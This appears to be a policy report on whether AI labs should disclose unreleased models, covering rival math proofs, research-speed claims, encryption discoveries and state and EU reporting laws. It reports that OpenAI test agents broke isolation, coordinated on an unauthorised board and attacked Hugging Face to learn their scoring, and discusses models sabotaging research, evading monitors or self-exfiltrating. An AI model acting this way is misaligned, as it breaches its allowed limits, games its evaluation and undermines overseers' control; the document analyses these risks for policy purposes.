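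Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, however, and outsiders can't check it without the agents' logs. TNW suggests it would also help to know which OpenAI products the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on data from them. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck said that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". According to OpenAI's published account, staff chose which problem to concentrate on, gave agents the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. Bubeck adds that the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so it may have managed the search without contributing to the mathematics.

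Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, news of the pair's work affected what the company did. The rumour suggested that an AI model could solve problems of this kind, which gave OpenAI a good reason to use a lot of computing power on them. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote. According to Bubeck, OpenAI also wanted to test the recent jump in its own model's performance. Without that new model, OpenAI might have got no results from following up the rumour.

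The case is still a weak argument for secrecy, because neither Anthropic nor the two mathematicians had announced anything when OpenAI began. The rumour spread because the work was secret, and it exaggerated what they had done. If they had announced solving the forced Euler problem but not Navier–Stokes, OpenAI would have had less reason to think that a Millennium problem had been solved. But it would also have known exactly which related problem could be solved, so it might have tried Navier–Stokes anyway.

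OpenAI didn't name Anthropic's official disclosures from the previous month as reasons for its effort. In August, Anthropic had revealed that Model 2 existed, with test results, and had published a new theorem from an unreleased research version of Claude. One episode can't establish a pattern, but a lab may react more strongly to news about a famous problem that it can try to solve immediately than to a small improvement on a rival's internal index.

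### The Riemann proof

The August theorem concerned the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic had asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. Claude failed, but it raised the best known lower bound in a related problem about the function's zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic said it didn't expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier.

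On 6 October, OpenAI published its own theorem about the zeta function, which rules out zeros with real part above 7/8. On 1 September, OpenAI had set its model to work on every open Millennium problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, so the theorem was not necessarily a reply to Anthropic.

Alpöge and Claude then proved the hypothesis in November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step within a day. On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

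The five-day delay before Alpöge published had more to do with Anthropic's share sale than with OpenAI. Alpöge said he found the proof late on Sunday 15 November and messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. The company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The shares began trading on Thursday, and Alpöge published on Friday. He called the timing "horrible" but said he couldn't bear to wait any longer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026).

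OpenAI may nevertheless have helped to make the proof possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's letter about the proof includes a timeline of the advances that led to it, starting with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October about a determinant named after the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of an argument by Stepanov. He and Claude finished it 41 days after OpenAI's announcement.

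This is the closest thing in the record to a proprietary cost. Its size is unclear because Anthropic was already working on the zeta function in August, and the timeline doesn't show how long the proof would have taken without OpenAI's result. The loss also came from publishing the mathematics. If OpenAI had announced only that its model could solve hard problems in number theory, Alpöge would have had nothing to build on.

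Rivals sometimes help each other more directly. Quanta Magazine reports that when Alpöge published another result with a confusing explanation, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of it. His proof made Alpöge's claim more credible.

### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The conjecture is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP and concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a square grid of numbers like the determinant, but with every minus sign in the formula changed to a plus. A computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n grid with a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of n. According to the conjecture, no fixed power of n is enough for the permanent.

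Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. Leaving out constants, Anthropic proved that computing the permanent takes at least

n^((log n)^(1/3))

operations, while OpenAI proved that it takes at least

n^((log n)^(1/4)).

In both formulas, the exponent keeps growing as n grows, so the number of operations eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. Either bound is therefore enough to prove the conjecture, but Anthropic's is stronger.

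OpenAI probably already had a proof and published it once Anthropic had gone first. It seems unlikely that OpenAI started only when it saw Anthropic's paper, because its Navier–Stokes effort took 105 hours, including the formal check, and OpenAI had described it as an exceptional use of computing. If OpenAI had started from Anthropic's argument, it would probably also have reached a bound at least as strong. If OpenAI already had a proof, Anthropic's disclosure changed when OpenAI published, and perhaps how carefully it prepared the paper, but not what its model could do.

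The next day, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, meaning that the best possible method for multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. OpenAI had already published a method that reached 9/4 in October, and its November paper showed that no method can do much better. The proof therefore seems more like a continuation of that work than a response to the Riemann proof four days earlier. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) places the November paper in the same collection as the October results.

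OpenAI added nine manuscripts to that collection on 24 November, bringing the total to 730, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026). The company described them as raw research data from testing its internal model on open problems. This suggests that the work was part of a continuing programme and would have produced results whatever Anthropic did. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts, who works in a field where OpenAI solved two of the main open problems that week, had the same impression. She writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the companies' "steady march through the field" was bound to arrive eventually.

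Anthropic made two more disclosures soon afterwards. On 30 November, it said that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. According to reports collected on AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page, the announcement followed a private meeting of specialists earlier that month, so Anthropic had been preparing it before OpenAI's latest results. On 2 December, eight days after those results, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, an old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The paper has no obvious mathematical connection to OpenAI's results.

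### What the dates can show

Some of these announcements would have fallen close together by chance. OpenAI made about six major mathematical announcements between 20 May, when it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and 24 November. That is roughly one a month. If they had come at random, the chance that at least one would follow a given Anthropic disclosure within four days is

1 − e^(−4/30), or about 12%.

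With six Anthropic disclosures, the chance that an OpenAI announcement would follow at least one of them within four days by chance is about 55%, so a four-day gap is weak evidence of a response. By the same calculation, the chance of an OpenAI announcement within a day of a given disclosure is about 3%, and the chance that it would also concern the same theorem is much smaller. The two VP ≠ VNP proofs are therefore better evidence of a reaction than the matrix multiplication result.

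This estimate is rough because labs don't publish at random. Their models reach similar levels of capability at similar times, and the labs test them on the same lists of famous problems, so coincidences are more likely than estimated.

In many apparent races between labs, a disclosure may prompt a rival to announce work that was already under way. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and had shared it with colleagues months before Alpöge's proof. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced Masullo's unfinished 900-page draft within hours of Alpöge's announcement, according to Williams. Vakil's announcement was almost certainly a response to Alpöge's, even though Masullo had begun the research independently.

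Labs can also respond in ways that don't show up in their next release. One example, though it involves a released model, is OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 Pro. After Google released the model in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and delayed several projects to move people and computing power to ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 a few weeks later, and reporters asked whether it was a response to Google.

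*OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the new model's release but wasn't the reason it came out that week. OpenAI had spent many months on the model, and some customers had been testing it for several weeks, which means OpenAI had finished it before the code red. Simo had an obvious reason to play down Google's influence, but the customers' early access supports her denial. OpenAI did react to Google by changing what its staff worked on, but the new model was mostly not part of that reaction.

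Outsiders know about the code red only because word of it got out. If a lab read a rival's system card and quietly moved researchers to a new project, the disclosure would seem to have had no effect. The public record therefore overrepresents announcements and other visible moves, which are easy to reschedule. It probably misses many changes in spending and research plans, which matter more for the speed of a race.

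### Figures for research speed

In 2026 the labs also began publishing figures for how much AI speeds up their own research. Anthropic said in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. State of Brand's *Anthropic's "AI Builds Itself" Story Lands Right on IPO Schedule* (2026) points out that the company was preparing to sell shares at the time. Anthropic had filed confidentially days earlier, so investors may have been a more important audience than rivals.

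All three leading labs had published something by November:

| Lab | What it reported | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (October) | Over 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024 | Amount of code |
| Anthropic (September) | Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August | Share of work, rated by Anthropic's own models |
| OpenAI (November) | Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours | Success rate on tasks that staff gave them |
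| Google DeepMind (October) | No significant speed-up | Trend in an internal capability index |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be taken at face value as putting Anthropic far ahead and Google DeepMind far behind. Even Anthropic's two figures for code can't be compared with each other, because one uses 2021 to 2025 as its baseline and the other uses 2024. The amount of code written is also a poor guide to progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, while each engineer was contributing dozens of times as much code.

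OpenAI's 46% is the average success rate for one kind of task. According to OpenAI, its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Converting the average into a speed-up requires knowing how much of a researcher's time such tasks take. Suppose that a successful agent saves all the time a task would have taken and a failed one wastes none. If these tasks fill a fifth of the working week, the agents save about 9% of the week, and the researcher works 1.1 times as fast. If they fill four-fifths, the researcher works nearly 1.6 times as fast.

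The labs also classify human and AI work differently. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude even when people supervise it. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If an engineer set a goal, let the model do the work and checked the result, Anthropic might count the work as led by Claude, while Google DeepMind might count it among the 88%.

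Google DeepMind's finding is the only one of the four that concerns the pace of progress, but it depends on how sensitive the index is. The lab's newest model at the time scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to extra computing and investment. A modest speed-up from AI would be hard to distinguish from the effects of those. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in Google's recent gains. Either the situation had changed within weeks, or the index measures something different from what Kavukcuoglu was describing.

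## What do outsiders gain from knowing, and what can it cost?

Besides rivals, the audience for news about an unreleased model includes companies whose software the model could break into, governments that may have to respond, and everyone who will live with whatever the lab builds next. The case for telling these groups depends largely on what they could do with the information.

### Dangers that come before release

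Governments usually require tests before a product goes on sale, because the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post from January 2025, argues that this approach doesn't suit powerful AI, since a lab can endanger the public just by having a model. Somebody may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or, while in use inside the company, it may pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

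A test just before release comes too late to address any of these risks. Theft is also the hardest of the three to rule out, because a lab can stop its staff from using a model, but thieves can take the files for as long as they exist. METR therefore wants labs to test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely. Anthropic took a step in this direction with 24 hours of checks on Claude Mythos Preview, but the checks missed the most worrying behaviour.

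METR also argues that people who bear a risk deserve to know what the lab is doing about it, and that independent experts should examine those measures. This argument is about consent, so it would hold even if the public could do nothing with the information. But sometimes knowledge is useful by itself. METR gives the example of image generators without safeguards, which can produce a realistic picture of almost anything. People who know such models exist can be more suspicious of photographs without anyone having to build a new defence.

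### Time to prepare

Most defences take longer. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, arguing that labs should disclose capabilities soon after noticing them, so the public has longer to prepare. Delaney and Acharya call the period between a capability's first appearance inside a lab and its release an "adaptation buffer". Security companies could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model.

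The value of early notice depends on how quickly a defender can prepare. Suppose a company needs four months to secure its systems, and attackers can use a new model from the day of release. If the company first hears about the model that day, it is exposed for four months, but three months' notice would cut that to one. A company that needs only one month to prepare gains nothing from the other two months, and a hospital that replaces its software every five years gains little from three months' notice.

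Advance notice also has to be specific enough for defenders to act on. Knowing that a model scored 15% higher on a hacking benchmark doesn't help a company decide which program to fix.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where people share AI models. According to METR's independent investigation in August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. No customer was involved, so this was the kind of danger METR had described 18 months earlier.

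Hugging Face probably couldn't have done much with advance knowledge of the agents' test scores. Anthropic had already announced in April that a leading model was too good at hacking for general release, which was reason enough to tighten security. And OpenAI couldn't have warned Hugging Face that it was the target without foreseeing the attack.

Information about the test itself would have been more useful, though the public didn't need it in advance. If an outside evaluator had known that OpenAI was about to run more than a thousand agents and was relying on isolation to contain them, the evaluator could have tried to find holes in the isolation first. If Hugging Face had known that such tests were going on and whom to call, it might have traced an intrusion faster.

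California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If so, an outsider with the same information might have foreseen it too. But outside evaluators have less time than a lab's own staff and know its systems less well, so they could easily have missed the problem.

### A check on insiders

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has argued that building advanced AI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. Few people would be in a position to notice that a model had the wrong goals and work out what to do about it. They would also control something very powerful, and nobody else would know enough to object.

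METR makes a similar point about employees who might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. Disclosure works against them indirectly, by giving courts, legislators and journalists something to ask about and by making it harder for a lab's leaders to use a model for purposes they would be embarrassed to defend. This works only if outsiders who learn what a model can do have some power over the lab. A government could also use what it learns to take control of the model.

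Disclosure also improves forecasts. If internal models are always three months ahead of public ones, a forecaster who watches only public models will be three months late but will get the pace right. A growing gap causes a worse error. Suppose the gap widens from two months to five over a year. The public then sees only nine months of progress in twelve months. If capabilities inside the labs were doubling every 3.6 months, outsiders would measure a doubling time of 4.8 months, and forecasts based on that figure would get further from the truth each year.

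### Would rivals speed up?

Kokotajlo once thought that announcing milestones on the way to human-level AI would make rivals race harder. He later concluded that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American labs have, whether or not the American public does. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

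Kokotajlo suggested that labs publish their most relevant internal measurements, let employees describe how they use internal models, and give outside researchers access. One critic thought this would greatly speed up other companies by showing them which research directions work and helping them raise very large investments. The critic also said that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Rivals might also train their own models on the outputs of the lab's model, a practice called distillation.

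The events of 2026 give both sides some support. The rumour about Anthropic's mathematics changed what OpenAI used its computers for, but that isn't evidence that the company started working harder overall. The rumour also reached OpenAI without an official disclosure.

Another participant in the exchange granted that a company acting alone has good reasons to keep quiet, but thought that a policy covering every company should be judged differently. The question then is whether labs would put more into safety if their American rivals were further behind. Suppose a lab has a three-month lead, and disclosure by everyone would cut it to two. The public loses two weeks of extra testing if the lab would have used half its lead for that, and none if it would have used the whole lead to get further ahead. The possible benefit is that better-informed people outside the industry might do something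 useful.

This participant also thought that investors and people in the industry basically know what is happening. The general public hears the same claims but can dismiss them as hype, because they don't come from a credible source. If so, the public learns more from disclosure than rivals do. That seems right for the broad picture, such as whether internal models are well ahead, but much less likely for details that would help a rival choose its next experiment.

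The critic also worried that openness may penalise careful labs. If the labs that guard their secrets best are also the most careful about safety, making every lab disclose would move information from them to reckless labs. The critic put the chance that public pressure would reduce spending on safety at between 2% and 20%, since labs might spend the money on public relations, legal problems and worries about the economy instead. The critic acknowledged that these were guesses, and still thought that more openness would probably increase spending on safety.

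They came closer to agreement on outside access. Kokotajlo proposed letting at least ten thousand researchers use every model that a lab still uses internally, under heavy monitoring. The monitoring would be difficult because researchers testing a model without safeguards will ask it for dangerous things, so their conversations will look like a criminal's. One suggestion was for people, with AI assistance, to check about 0.1% of conversations. If they chose these at random, there would be only about a 10% chance that they read any of the harmful conversations of a user who had 100. The monitoring would therefore depend mostly on the AI picking out the conversations that deserve a closer look.

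### Would thieves take notice?

Delaney and Acharya point out that a thief who wants to overtake the leading labs needs their newest internal model, because a released one is already months old. They were worried about how well labs could protect such models. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security, from keeping out amateur hackers to keeping out the world's most capable attackers. In 2025, Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as meeting the second-lowest level.

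METR accepts that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret provides some protection. It compares responsible disclosure to how security researchers handle software flaws, which they don't announce as soon as they find them. A reader commenting on Transformer's article complains that advocates of transparency seldom explain how to get its benefits without leaking information to rival labs and hostile states.

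This objection is strongest when a disclosure is specific. Foreign intelligence services already know that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have valuable models, so a general statement about capability adds little danger. But announcing that a model can defeat a particular kind of security makes that model much more attractive to steal.

### Two discoveries about encryption

Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem at the end of 2026. Much of the internet's security depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a similar problem about points on a curve. A large quantum computer could break both, though nobody has built one. The US standards agency NIST has therefore chosen post-quantum replacements that run on ordinary computers. Two of them, ML-KEM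 and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November concerned these replacements. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models had found a quantum method that could in theory solve the underlying lattice problem faster than any known before. It is far slower than existing attacks on the versions in use. A review group of 21 cryptographers calculated that breaking those versions this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. Openness was easy in this case because nobody can use the method. Anthropic gave drafts to independent cryptographers and the government two weeks before the announcement, and it published the papers so that others could check them.

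The labs handled a second discovery very differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

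The second discovery was a reason to switch to the new standards sooner. Someone who knew only about the first could have wrongly concluded that, if AI had found a flaw in those standards, it made sense to wait for better ones.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers. The inference was natural, but it would have meant that the NSA was responding to a weakness in the new standards by telling people to adopt them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the connection was unclear and that the NSA had not changed its advice on the lattice standards.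 The labs said three days later that the two discoveries were unrelated.

Some technology companies knew more than their customers did. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) carried the names of eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. It urged everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible but gave no reason. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects public reactions, including one from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. He confirmed that his company "were briefed on something" but said he couldn't share all the details, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

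Outside experts had to guess. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* that the explanation could be a new attack that works on ordinary computers, a more efficient quantum attack, or a better way of correcting errors in quantum computers. Postlethwaite said that no public information favoured any of the three. But Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, had inferred from the NSA's advice that the most common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

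He seems to have been right about where the problem was. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, describes a *New York Times* report of 7 December that the weakness affects elliptic-curve cryptography. If that is accurate, hiding which system was affected kept it from a skilled reader for about a day, while people who run ordinary websites got contradictory advice. Withholding the method made more sense, since attackers need it and people can replace their encryption without it.

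### What the delay and the rumours cost

The *Times* also reported that Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least October, at least a month before the public warning. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can break the encryption. Each month an organisation puts off switching, adversaries can store another month of its messages. An earlier warning could have led many organisations to switch sooner. But the government needed time to confirm the discovery and decide what to recommend, and a warning without advice might have caused more alarm than it prevented.

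A warning can also help attackers, even if it leaves out the method. The labs say they found the weaknesses separately, but according to Tangermann, the *Times* reported that OpenAI "managed to replicate" Anthropic's discovery in November. If OpenAI had heard that there was something to find, that may have helped it succeed. The NSA's warning has now given everyone a similar hint. How much this matters depends on how soon others would have thought of looking. The general idea was already public by September, when *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) suggested that AI mathematics might break public-key encryption.

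In their joint statement, the labs argue that American companies aren't the only ones doing such research. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her main point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) is that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. That is a good reason to do the research and tell defenders about it, but a weaker reason to tell everyone at once.

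In this case the hype came before the disclosure, although opponents of disclosure often say that disclosure feeds hype. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*, reports that Elon Musk told his followers he had heard from a "few people" that an AI lab could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, Anthropic's shares then rose by more than 15% on the Monday, before the company published its much less dramatic lattice papers that evening. He attributes the rise to the rumour, which is plausible, though share prices move for many reasons.

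The official statements left out so much that they didn't end the speculation. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the labs nor the government had said whether the discovery broke the affected systems or only weakened them. Some people online feared that banks were days from disaster. Britain's cyber security agency had by then confirmed the discovery was real. The agency's chief technical officer called it new and valid, but no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

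The labs' plans may be the best public clue to how serious the problem is. Switching to the new standards early is expensive, so the labs' timetable is more informative than their reassurances. Both labs had expected to finish moving their systems in several years' time, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. US government agencies have until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems.

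### Which facts are worth sharing?

The table lists the main kinds of information about an unreleased model, starting with those that benefit the public most relative to how much they help a competitor. The ratings are rough judgments based on the cases so far.

| Information | What outsiders can do with it | Help to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and failed safeguards | Check whether they have the same problem | Low |
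| Whether staff use the model, and how the lab monitors it | Question the lab and look for gaps | Low, if the lab leaves out details useful to thieves |
| General capability level | Prepare defences and improve forecasts | Low to moderate, since it may prompt rivals to spend more |
| Which outside systems the model can defeat | Replace or repair those systems | Moderate, and it shows attackers where to look |
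| How much the model speeds up research | Judge how soon more powerful models will arrive | Moderate, and higher if the evidence shows what worked |
| A full scientific result | Check it and build on it | High for related problems |
| Training methods and methods of attack | Very little, except for specialists | High |

Accident reports rank first because a lab that learns how another's safeguards failed can fix its own without getting better at building powerful models. Labs have reasons to keep accidents quiet, such as avoiding lawsuits, but that secrecy protects the company, not the public.

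Research speed is the hardest item in the table to place. A government that wants to act before AI can build its own successors needs this information more than almost anything else listed. But the best evidence is a lab's records of which tasks it has handed to its models and how well that worked, and a rival could use those records as a guide. METR's headline figure for Anthropic probably gave rivals little they could copy, but the public had to take much of the reasoning behind it on trust.

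## What must labs report now, and what would a fuller rule require?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest labs to report on the dangers of using their own models internally, normally every three months. New York will require the same from January 2027. Neither state asks how capable an unreleased model is, and the reports on internal use are confidential.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

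A lab's main public duty is to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. The report must summarise the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

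A lab must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model. Deployment doesn't include use by the lab's own staff or access given to outsiders mainly for evaluation. Anthropic therefore didn't have to publish one when its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview widely in February 2026, but it probably had to in April, when it gave partner organisations access. Model 2 has no outside users, so the duty doesn't apply to it.

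The law covers internal use through confidential reports. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and explains to the office in writing. Only officials who need the information may see the summary, and nobody can obtain it through a public records request.

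The words "any assessment" weaken the duty, since a lab that rarely assesses its internal use has little to summarise. A lab must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. How much the office learns therefore depends partly on what each lab has promised to assess. For example, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic's safety policy commits its Risk Reports to cover internal models that may be riskier than its public ones. If a lab put such a promise in its California framework, the state could enforce it.

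This gives labs a reason to promise less. ARI's advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits the law with holding developers to their own commitments but argues that transparency alone is not enough.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the lab made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban covers voluntary claims about unreleased models as well as formal reports. But it doesn't cover a claim that a model is brilliant at mathematics, so a lab can exaggerate that ability without breaking this rule.

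The law requires labs to report only a narrow set of accidents. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count even when nobody is hurt, but only if it clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

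OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the break-in, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it a month after the break-in. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, also recommends making sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

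Employees are another source of information. The law protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority, but it doesn't protect someone who tells a reporter that an unreleased model is far better than the public realises.

### New York and the other states

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the text, copies much of SB 53, including its size thresholds and its definition of deployment. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries of internal-use risk.

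New York's version is stronger in several ways. A lab can replace the three-month schedule only if the office agrees. Labs must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. The office may also share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's law provides for sharing only incident reports and reports from employees.

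The most important difference may be that New York's office can write new rules, including further reporting or publication requirements. It could ask labs about the capabilities of their unreleased models without waiting for the legislature, provided it can tie the request to safety and transparency. A separate New York State Senate bill from May 2026 would require the office to set minimum standards for labs' safety frameworks by July 2028, which would limit how much labs gain by promising little in them.

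Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let labs meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. California and New York allow this only for incident reports. A new federal reporting rule wouldn't by itself end the summaries of internal-use risk, though Congress could override the state laws.

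### Europe and the federal framework

The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but labs that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A lab that signs must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model by the time it puts the model on the European market. Charnock and colleagues note that this report must describe how the lab has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office can therefore learn how a lab has used a model internally, though usually only afterward. Throughout a model's life, labs must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

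The AI Act itself comes closest to requiring a lab to reveal that an unreleased model exists. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of California's threshold. The notice reveals the scale of the training but not what the model can do. The Act also mainly covers models that companies supply to the European market, so it is doubtful that a lab must give notice of a model it uses only internally, such as Model 2.

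In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the federal government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement. Testers would learn much more from access to a model than from a summary of its risks, but they would get access late, and might never get it if the lab doesn't release the model. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed one.

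| Rules | What they require about unreleased models | Who receives it | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summary of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the lab's own reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Summary of risk from internal use | Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
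| EU Code | Past and planned uses of the model, including internal ones | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the European market | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal framework | Access to the model | Federal government | Up to 30 days before release | None |

The maximum European fine for a lab with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. A California fine would be too small to affect such a lab's decisions, except through bad publicity.

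### Why a risk report can hide a jump in capability

The two states ask about risk, which depends on a lab's safeguards as well as its model. Suppose a model that tries to sabotage the lab's research would succeed 2% of the time unmonitored, and the lab's monitoring misses one attempt in ten. Each attempt then has a 0.2% chance of success. If the lab later switches to a model that would succeed 20% of the time unmonitored, but improves its monitoring to miss only one attempt in a hundred, the chance is still 0.2%.

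The lab could truthfully report the same risk both times, even though the second model is ten times as good at sabotage. An official who read only those summaries would have no reason to think much had changed. But if somebody stole the second model, the lab's monitoring would no longer limit the risk.

A capability report, by contrast, can make a well-guarded model seem more dangerous than it is, and it is more useful to rivals than a risk summary. These are decent reasons for legislators to have started with risk. Risk summaries may well describe capabilities in passing, but a government that wants to know how quickly AI is improving inside the labs can't rely on them to do so.

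### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, despite the executive order's wording.

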